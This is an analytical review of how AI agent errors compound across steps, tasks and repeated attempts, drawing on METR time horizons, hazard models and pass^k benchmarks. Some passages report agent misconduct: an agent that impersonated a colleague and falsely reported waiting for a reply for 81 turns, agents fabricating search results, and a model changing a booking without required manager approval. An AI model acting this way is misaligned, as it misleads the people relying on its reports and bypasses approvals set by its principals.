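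Off-path calls are not necessarily errors. An agent that reads ten files in a row with an unusual tool makes ten off-path calls without doing anything wrong. The clustering was also nearly as strong in successful runs as in failed runs (20.7 points versus 24.7). Lee acknowledges that an unmeasured difference between runs could affect both the choice of tools and the outcome.

Wang and colleagues give similar warnings about other records. They cite SWE-agent, an early coding agent that used GPT-4. Its edits to code eventually worked 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This gap could arise even if failed attempts did no harm. Suppose 77.8% of edits are easy and work at once, while the other 22.2% are hard, always fail at first, and eventually work 57.2% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.778 + 0.222 × 0.572 = 90.5%.

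They also cite data from attempts to predict whether an agent will fail. Early in a run, the predictions barely beat chance at telling successful runs from failed runs of the same task, so much of their apparent accuracy came from telling hard tasks from easy ones. This fits Lee's comparison, in which successful and failed attempts at the same task followed the usual path about equally closely in the first half of a run.

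### Where errors enter and whether agents recover

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. They used Claude to find the earliest error in each run that contributed to the final failure. The median error came 18% of the way through the run. In the larger of their two collections, the median gap between this error and the failed result was two thirds of the run. About 42% of the errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were made-up information, such as a search result the agent had never obtained.

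In another benchmark, an agent's early error made every later step useless. The agent, working in a simulated company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Counting those turns as separate errors would make its accuracy per step look very low, although they all had the same cause.

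In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but the agents acted on it in only seven. They attempted a repair in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no repair fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but was still based on the same mistaken belief.

Agents do sometimes recover from errors, but the study includes only failed runs and tracks an error in each that led to the failure, so an error that the agents fully repaired would not qualify. The records still contain some successful repairs. In 11 runs, human annotators had blamed an earlier error than the one Wang and colleagues identified, and in most of these the agents had repaired the earlier error and then failed for another reason. To estimate a recovery rate, researchers would need to follow every error, including those in successful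 runs.

Recovery depends partly on how visible the error is. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Kraishan (2026) in which agents flagged an explicit error message from a tool in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tests agents with unreliable tools, finds that accuracy falls as tasks need more tools. The more effective agents recovered by using new observations to revise their reasoning, not just by making more calls.

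Some failures have nothing to do with the agents' decisions. In 26 of 58 runs of the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Such a crash ends the run however accurate the individual steps are, so a product of step accuracies leaves out this common cause of failure.

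### Four requests in one conversation

Most large benchmarks publish success on whole tasks, not on individual calls. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, come close to publishing both. Their benchmark, WildToolBench, has 256 conversations with four requests each, and a request takes about two tool-call steps on average. They report accuracy on the first, second, third and fourth request, and how often a model got all four right. Multiplying the four accuracies gives the product prediction.

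| Model | Product of the four accuracies | All four right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 13.0% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5% | 14.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.6% | 12.5% |
| o1 | 11.6% | 12.1% |
| Grok 4 | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| ToolACE2 8B | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Mean of 16 leading models | 7.7% | 9.7% |

Joint accuracy is above the product for 15 of the 16 models. The standard error is about two points, so most of the individual differences could be noise, and the models all faced the same conversations. Still, the pattern across models suggests positive dependence.

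These accuracies come from within the conversations, so their product already includes any load effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy falls from 70% on the first request to 45% on the fourth. Raising the first-request accuracy to the fourth power would predict 24%, but the actual figure is 14%, so the fall in accuracy outweighs the positive dependence. Later requests are also harder because they rely more on information from earlier in the conversation, so the fall is not purely a load effect.

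The positive dependence has at least two possible causes. Yu and colleagues suggest that models imitate their own earlier responses, for example by calling a tool again when they should ask the user a question. The conversations also differ in difficulty. Models did worse when the user switched more often between kinds of request, and pooling easy and hard conversations would produce positive dependence even if no error affected any other.

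### Workflows of twenty subtasks

The gap is much larger in a benchmark of business software. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on individual subtasks, such as renewing an expired login or correcting a rejected request, and on workflows built from up to 20 of them. Models passed 92.9% of the individual subtasks. For nine workflows of 20 subtasks, the product of the subtask pass rates was 41.4%, but the models passed 74.4% of the time. The nine exclude two workflows that no model ever passed, and including them lowers the pass rate to 60.9%.

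Wan and colleagues conclude that the usual account of compounding errors, which assumes independence, does not fit the data, and they offer two explanations. The first is positive dependence, meaning that a model that handles the early parts of a workflow tends to handle the later parts too. The second is that the grading is selective, checking only the final answer, the final state of the system, and the earlier results that later steps need.

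The selective grading probably matters a lot. Successful runs of the 20-subtask workflows used a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask, so agents evidently did not have to complete all 20 separately. With independent errors, requiring about seven average subtasks to succeed would give a pass rate of 74.4%. The product of all 20 accuracies is therefore not a fair prediction of success on these workflows, and the 33-point gap can't be used to measure dependence.

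Two of the nine workflows accounted for 169 of the 219 failed runs. In almost all of those 169 runs, the agent brought the system into the right state but then gave an answer that the grading program rejected. On the other seven workflows, the models passed about 92.5% of the time, almost exactly their pass rate on a single subtask. Success in this benchmark therefore depended less on the number of subtasks than on whether a workflow contained one particular difficulty.

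### When success on long tasks falls below the prediction

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report the opposite kind of gap in *Beyond pass@1*. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs across two agent designs. With the standard design, mean success was 76.3% on short tasks (up to five minutes for a person), 59.8% on medium tasks (up to half an hour), 50.5% on long tasks (up to two hours) and 52.1% on very long tasks.

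Khanal and colleagues compare these results with a prediction that treats a medium task as two short tasks in a row and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so its predicted success rate on long tasks is 0.758^4 = 33.0%, but its actual rate was 22.2%. They say such shortfalls are consistent with positively correlated errors, because an agent that makes a wrong call tends to persist in its error.

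This explanation gets the direction of the effect wrong, since positive correlation makes complete success more likely when accuracy on each part stays the same. With four parts at 75.8% each, a phi of 0.2 in a beta-binomial model would raise the chance of getting all four right from 33% under independence to 44%. If the errors always coincided, the chance would be 75.8%. A result of 22.2% requires either negative correlation or lower accuracy on the parts. If errors were independent, a drop in accuracy on each part from 75.8% to 68.6% would be enough.

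Persistent errors can reduce success only by preventing recovery. Suppose an agent usually notices and repairs its wrong calls in short tasks but builds on them in long ones. More of its errors then go unrepaired, so each part of a long task is less likely to end correctly. The shortfall in success comes from this lower accuracy, not from the correlation between errors.

The other models don't show a consistent shortfall either:

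| Model | Short tasks | Medium: predicted | Medium: actual | Long: predicted | Long: actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 96.0% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 86.3% | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 65.3% | 59.6% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
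| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 55.8% | 44.4% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Six of the ten models score below the prediction on medium tasks, but eight score above it on long tasks. Even Qwen3 30B scores 34.3% on very long tasks, above the 33.0% predicted for long ones.

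The predictions have little basis, because nobody knows how many short tasks equal one long task. The ratio is often much more than four when measured by human working time, but it can be much less when measured by tool calls, since some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight calls. If the ratio were 5.4, the prediction for Qwen3 30B would be 22.2%.

Long tasks also involve different kinds of work from short ones. A short software task might be fixing a bug in one function, while a long one might be adding a login system across several parts of a program. In software engineering, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. If errors compounded only with working time, the two drops would not differ this much.

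Khanal and colleagues also cite early failures as evidence of correlated errors. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed any subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. But errors in earlier subtasks can't have caused these failures, because the agent never completed the first one. It is more likely that the first subtask was harder or the prompt was harder to act on.

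The limits on each run may have contributed too. Runs ended after 70 steps or 120,000 tokens of input, or when the agent made the same call three times within six steps. Long tasks are more likely to reach these limits, which can stop an agent that would otherwise have recovered.

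## What success rates on longer tasks can show

An agent's success rate usually falls as tasks get longer. Researchers can check whether the decline matches the curve that the product rule predicts for many equally reliable steps, even if they have no record of the agent's steps.

### Constant hazard and half-life

The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute, given that it has not failed so far. If it is 1% in every minute, the agent completes a one-hour task 0.99^60 = 55% of the time and a two-hour task 30% of the time. This is the product rule with minutes as the parts. In continuous time, a constant hazard rate λ gives

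S(t) = e^(−λt)

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t. The half-life, ln 2/λ, is the length at which success falls to 50%, or about 69 minutes in this example. An agent that has already worked for an hour without failing still has a 50% chance of lasting another 69 minutes.

Under this model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% of the time on tasks about a seventh as long, and 99% of the time on tasks one sixty-ninth as long. An agent with a half-life of one hour reaches 99% only on tasks of 52 seconds or less.

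### METR's time horizons

The best-known data on task length come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. They measured the length of a task by how long it takes a person, not by how long the agent works. They then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

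S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR (2026) gives the time horizon at any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the time a task takes a human when the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

In 2025, the best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and the horizon of leading models was doubling about every seven months. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The update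 also added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Long horizons are hard to measure precisely. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more certain than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

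### A rough fit to a constant hazard

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that exponential decay fits the data from Kwa and colleagues about as well as METR's curve, with one free parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a half-life of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured value was 15 minutes, and the difference is within the noise. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

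He adds that a constant hazard can explain why the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at the same pace, since halving the hazard doubles both. But both horizons would also grow at the same pace under any other success curve that stretches to longer tasks without changing shape, so this is not evidence for a constant hazard in particular.

Ord claimed only that a constant hazard was roughly right for these tasks, and he called for a formal statistical comparison. He warned that the result might not carry over to other work, because these tasks could all be scored by a program, involved no other agents, and had loose resource limits.

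The constant-hazard model didn't fit the results for people who attempted the tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then give a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was more than 20%. People may be better than the agents at correcting mistakes, or the human data may mix people of different ability, each with a constant hazard. Ord noted that differences between tasks could distort the agents' curves in the same way.

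### The Weibull revision

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard model of how long things last:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s stretches the curve, and the shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes with t. Each time t doubles, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(k−1), so it stays constant if k is 1, doubles if k is 2, falls by 24% if k is 0.6, and falls by 35% if k is 0.37.

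Ord reports Hamilton's estimates of k as about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. The table shows how much k matters for agents that all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Shape k | Success on 6-minute tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 93% | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
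| 0.6 | 84% | 9% | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 | 74% | 22% | 0.04 seconds |

A lower k therefore means more success on long tasks but less on short ones. The very short 99% horizons are extrapolations far beyond the data. Ord reports that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, which gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long. He considers the true 99% horizon very uncertain.

He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as its simpler special case. But the models' agreement is weak evidence about how agents behave during a task, because they all attempted tasks from the same suite. If something about those tasks lowers k for one model, it probably lowers k for the others too.

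### Falling hazards from a mixture of tasks

Differences between tasks can make the hazard seem to fall when it is constant in every task. Suppose that half the tasks of each length have a hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a hazard of 0.5. The success rate on tasks of t hours is then

½e^(−0.1t) + ½e^(−0.5t)

The pooled hazard is the rate at which this falls, relative to its current value.

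| Task length | Success rate | Pooled hazard per hour | Share of successes on low-hazard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0.30 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 59% | 0.22 | 69% |
| 5 hours | 34% | 0.15 | 88% |
| 10 hours | 19% | 0.11 | 98% |

The pooled hazard falls because the agent fails most of the high-hazard tasks early, so low-hazard tasks make up a growing share of the successes. This is the shared-cause model again, with task difficulty as the cause. Although each task's hazard is constant, a Weibull curve through the success rates at one hour and ten hours has a k of 0.78, which is inside the range for leading models.

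Zhao proves that whenever β is 1 or less, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces METR's curve exactly. Zhao then lets the hazard change during a task, following a Weibull curve that has the same shape k for every task but is scaled by each task's difficulty. A fitted METR curve is compatible with any k of at least β, and a fitted Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 is compatible with any k of at least 0.6. The hazard within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and no amount of data on success rates would settle which.

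The curve does set a lower limit on k. In this model, the hazard within tasks must rise if β is greater than 1, which is the case when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, is almost exactly at the boundary.

Human time may also be a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The more natural explanation is that the suite's 30-minute tasks are not much harder for AI than its 2-minute ones, although on a success curve this looks like an interval in which agents almost never fail.

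### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish the explanations. In the example, the agent succeeds in 34.4% of runs on five-hour tasks. If all five-hour tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 0.344² ≈ 11.9% of the time. In the mixture, both succeed 18.7% of the time, because successes are concentrated on the low-hazard tasks.

That 18.7% is also the success rate on ten-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, two five-hour runs carry the same total risk as one ten-hour run of a task with the same hazard. Zhao extends this to other shapes:

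P(two runs of length t both succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If k is 0.5, succeeding on both of two runs is as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long. If k is 2, the equivalent task is 1.4 times as long. We can therefore estimate k by comparing single-run and two-run success rates, provided runs of the same task are independent and the spread of difficulty is the same at every length.

METR's tasks differ a lot. Zhao cites a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that a model's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under independence.

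After allowing for these differences, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the main analyses, no model's 95% confidence interval for k lay entirely below 1. The interval lay entirely above 1 for all five models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes in METR's older data, and for nine of the ten such models in the newer data. Taken at face value, this means these models' hazards rise during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised conclusion.

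But the evidence for a rising hazard is fragile. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten intervals in the newer data lay entirely above 1. Runs launched together may also share a technical problem, which would make their outcomes agree more often and raise the estimate of k.

### What step outcomes add

Even a precise estimate of k describes how the hazard changes during a task only if the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It would be violated by a load effect, in which longer tasks have a higher hazard from the start. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant throughout each task but proportional to the task's length, at 0.1 per hour for one-hour tasks, 0.2 for two-hour tasks and 0.4 for four-hour tasks. Its success rates are then 90%, 67% and 20%. These lie on a Weibull curve with a k of 2, which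 suggests a rising hazard even though the hazard is constant within each run.

Researchers can't learn this from repeated runs, because each task has only one length. Zhao proves that if final outcomes are compatible with the prefix assumption, no statistical method can use them to detect that the assumption is false. Researchers need to record whether a run is still correct at some fixed point, and to compare tasks of different lengths that begin the same way.

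Zhao built such tasks from chains of arithmetic. Each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. Each 24-step chain is identical to the first half of a 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. In a similar test with chains of 48 and 96 steps, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer chains.

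Both versions had the same steps, so these are load effects. For Qwen3-8B, most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss.

Step-by-step records also show how the hazard changes within a run. If it never rose, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the 48-step success rate averaged 49.5 percentage points below that. But when Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and presented the remaining steps as a new task, it failed about as rarely as on an ordinary chain of 24. The later steps were therefore no harder in themselves, and the extra failures could have come from the longer lists, the model's own earlier reasoning or both.

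The experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail badly, so it's unclear how to interpret Zhao's estimates of k for METR's models. But the experiments used two fairly small models on artificial calculations without tools, so they don't establish that METR's tasks violate the assumption.

### A second data set from Project Euler

Holmes and Schmitt (2026) tested exponential decay on different tasks in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*. They used data from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require both an insight and a program. The data cover 50 problems and 3,840 attempts by AI systems. They measured human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest solution times, counted from when a problem appeared on the site.

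For each of 22 models or agent set-ups, Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems into six groups by how long they take humans and calculated the average success rate in each group. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these rates, forcing it to start at 100% for a task of zero length. The median R², the share of variation that the line explains, was 0.92. GPT-5.4 had an R² of 0.994 and a half-life of 4.07 hours, while GPT-5.1 had an R² of 0.472. When they let the line start anywhere, the median starting point was 106%, close to the 100% that exponential decay requires.

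An R² above 0.9 from six averages is weak evidence for a constant hazard, because any success rate that falls fairly smoothly will give a high R². In the earlier mixture of tasks, the pooled hazard falls from 0.30 to 0.13 over six hours, yet a line fitted in the same way to the logarithms of the mixture's success rates at each hour from one to six has an R² of 0.95.

The test is even less demanding because Holmes and Schmitt left out groups in which a model never succeeded, which could hide a success rate that falls faster than exponentially on the hardest problems. There is also little data on the part of the curve where a constant hazard and a falling one differ most, because only three or four of the 50 problems lie beyond the 50% horizon for the strongest models. METR's curve gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 4.28 hours, close to the half-life from the exponential fit.

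Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. When Holmes and Schmitt based them on the 50 fastest solvers instead of the five fastest, GPT-5.4's horizon on METR's curve rose from 4.28 to 107 hours. Many of the slower solvers probably started late. The change lengthens the times by different factors, so it can alter the curve's shape as well as its scale.

The way these problems are solved is the best reason not to infer a chain of independent steps from the fit. Holmes and Schmitt point out that a Project Euler problem often depends on finding one mathematical simplification, after which little work remains. So success can decline roughly exponentially with human time even on tasks that don't resemble a long series of equally risky steps.

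### Exponential decay without independent errors

Even a perfectly exponential curve would not prove that errors are independent. The agent in the earlier example gets 95% of steps right after a correct step but only 50% after a wrong one. Starting from a correct step, its chance of getting the next N steps right is 0.95^N, an exponential curve with a half-life of 13.5 steps. Because this curve counts only flawless runs, it can't reveal the dependence between the agent's errors, which planted-error experiments can detect.

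A good exponential fit also doesn't imply that agents recover badly from errors, although Ord first suggested it did. An agent that makes ten serious errors an hour and repairs nine has the same hazard as one that makes a single error an hour and doesn't repair it. In Zhao's model, the curve can be exactly exponential even when the hazard rises during every task, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

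A good fit is still useful for prediction, whatever causes the failures. It means that doubling the length of a task roughly squares the success rate, for tasks of the same kind and within the range of lengths tested. An evaluator who knows an agent's success rates on one-hour and four-hour tasks can estimate its rate on similar two-hour tasks. Predicting 99% reliability or success on much longer tasks is far riskier, because curves that agree near the 50% horizon can differ by a factor of 20 or more at the extremes.

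## Repeated attempts and several models on the same question

Accuracies can also be multiplied across several answers to the same question, whether from repeated attempts by one model or from different models. Each answer comes from its own prompt, so there is no load effect, and any gap between the joint result and the product comes from dependence. This dependence is usually positive and often very large, because all the answers are affected by how hard the question is.

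### Succeeding in every attempt

A customer-service agent that handles the same kind of request thousands of times has to get it right every time. To measure this, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. The benchmark gives an agent the databases, tools and written policies of a shop or an airline, and another language model plays the customer. The customer's goal stays the same in every attempt, but the wording changes. An attempt passes if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent has told the customer everything required.

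If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 15 successes in 20 attempts, the formula gives a 5.1% chance that eight attempts all succeed. The simpler estimate, (15/20)^8, gives 10.0%. It is too high on average because the observed success rate varies by chance, and overestimating the rate raises its eighth power more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

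GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of its attempts at the shop tasks. If every attempt had an independent 61.2% chance of success, it would succeed in all eight attempts at a task 2.0% of the time. Its actual rate, called pass^8, was a little under 25%.

Attempts can be independent within each task and still produce this gap, as with pooled pairs of easy and hard questions. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts at half the tasks and 30% of attempts at the other half. Its average success rate is 60%, and the eighth power of that is 1.7%. But the agent succeeds eight times in a row on 43.0% of the easier tasks and 0.007% of the harder ones, so its pass^8 is 21.5%.

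### Newer results

Later benchmarks have kept the same design. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telephone-company support, where the customer also has to operate tools. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added 97 banking tasks that require an agent to find the relevant rules in about 700 documents. The highest pass^4 on these tasks was 13.4%, from a version of GPT-5.2 that succeeded in 24.7% of single attempts, whereas the product rule predicts 0.4%. When the researchers supplied the necessary documents, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 39.7% of single attempts and had a pass^4 of 26.8%, whereas the product rule predicts 2.5%. Attempts at the same task therefore have something in common besides the difficulty of finding documents.

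Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested more recent models on ThinkingBox, a set of 507 business tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times. The paper's standard errors show how much success rates vary between tasks, which determines the correlation between two attempts at the same task across the whole benchmark. The table uses the beta-binomial model with that correlation.

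| Model | Average success | Correlation between attempts | pass^20: product | pass^20: beta-binomial | pass^20: measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 0.82 | 0.03% | 52% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 0.47 | 0.001% | 16% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 0.47 | 0.0002% | 12% | 10.9% |

The beta-binomial model uses only the average and the spread of success rates, but is within five percentage points for all three models. The product is too low by a factor of more than 1,000.

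*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) notes that models rank differently on average success and repeatable success. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly equal averages, 58.3% and 57.4%, but the same standard errors imply correlations between attempts of 0.85 and 0.47. GPT-6 Astra should therefore succeed in both of two attempts about 55% of the time, and Kimi-K3 about 44%.

A model can also make the same mistake consistently. In one task, a traveller asks to move from a suite to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After reinforcement learning on other tasks, it did not change the booking in any of 20 attempts.

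*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness by dividing pass^k by average success. By the chain rule, this ratio is the chance that the remaining attempts all succeed given that the first one did. It is 71% for Opus 5 over 20 attempts and 31% for Kimi-K3. But an agent that always solved the same 10% of tasks and never solved the rest would score 100%, so the ratio is useful only alongside the average.

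Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for all models. This gap shows that outcomes vary between attempts, not that failures are correlated. If an agent had a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt at every task, it would succeed at least once in five attempts (pass@5) on 99% of tasks and every time (pass^5) on 8%. If it always succeeded on 60% of tasks and always failed on the rest, both figures would be 60%. Real models fall in between. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the ThinkingBox tasks at least once and 10.9% every time, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 78% of tasks.

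### When one right answer is enough

People who consult several models often hope that at least one will be right, so they multiply error rates instead of accuracies. If three models each get 20% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8% of questions.

Now suppose that all three fail on the same 10% of questions and err independently on the rest. To keep each model's overall error rate at 20%, the error rate on the rest must be one ninth. All three are then wrong on

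0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1%

of questions, nearly 13 times as many. More models with the same weakness could never bring this below 10%.

| Requirement | Independent errors | Same 10% of questions wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three right | 51.2% | 63.2% |
| At least two right | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| At least one right | 99.2% | 89.9% |

Each model has the same accuracy in both columns. Correlation helps when every answer must be right, as with components in series, and hurts when one right answer is enough, as with components in parallel. It has little effect on a majority vote here, but a majority vote also gains much less from the extra models than the last row suggests. A single right answer is useful only if someone can recognise it.

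### How often models agree on a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of errors across models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

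When both models in a pair were wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, the fitted agreement is about 74% for two models from different developers that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

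This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it can't show how often both are wrong. Two models with 20% error rates could both err on the 4% of questions that independence predicts and still always choose the same wrong option. The 60% figure therefore can't replace a correlation in the three-model calculation. It matters more for voting, since wrong answers can win a vote only if they match.

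Another experiment by Kim and colleagues does suggest that models err on the same questions. They used the best model from each developer as a judge, counting other models' answers as right if they matched the judge's. The judges generally overstated the accuracy of weaker models. When the judge is wrong, a weaker model gains credit if it makes the same mistake and loses credit if it is right. If this raises the weaker model's score overall, it must have erred on more than half of the questions the judge got wrong. For a model with an overall accuracy above 50%, that is more than would be expected if its errors were independent of the judge's.

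They also simulated job applications in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model ranked highest. With 20 firms, 0.75^20 = 0.3% of applicants would get no interview if the rankings were unrelated. With the models' actual rankings, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have suited the job poorly, so shared rejections are not necessarily shared errors.

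### Tempting options and wrong answer keys

Unrelated models can agree on wrong answers. If a question's three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of all mistakes, two unrelated models that both err will choose the same wrong option 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give only 33%, so it is a low baseline for questions designed to include a plausible wrong answer.

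Wrong answer keys have an even stronger effect. Suppose the key marks two models wrong on the same 10% of questions, but these include 3% of all questions where the key is wrong and both models gave the same correct answer. If the models agree a third of the time on the remaining 7%, their measured agreement on the questions marked wrong for both is 53%. For two stronger models that are both marked wrong on only 5% of questions, including the same 3%, it is 73% if they also agree a third of the time on the rest. Wrong keys could therefore make the errors of more accurate models appear more strongly correlated, because these models make fewer real errors.

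The same problem affects repeated attempts, since a model fails a faulty task every time. When Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed runs by GPT-4o, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. In the three-model example, the shared 10% could consist entirely of faulty questions. A second model would then add little to the measured score because of the faulty questions, rather than because all the models lacked the same knowledge.

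### Errors that averaging can't remove

Numerical estimates allow a more detailed test, because the errors have a size and a direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions and measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2. They divided each error into three parts:

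error = the model's overall bias + its average deviation on that question + random scatter

The scatter was almost perfectly independent. Once they removed the average error for each question and run, the correlation between answers from the same model was between −0.010 and 0.032. But the deviations on individual questions accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variance in errors, and every sample from the model shares them. In terms of mean squared error, 30 answers were therefore worth only

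30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10

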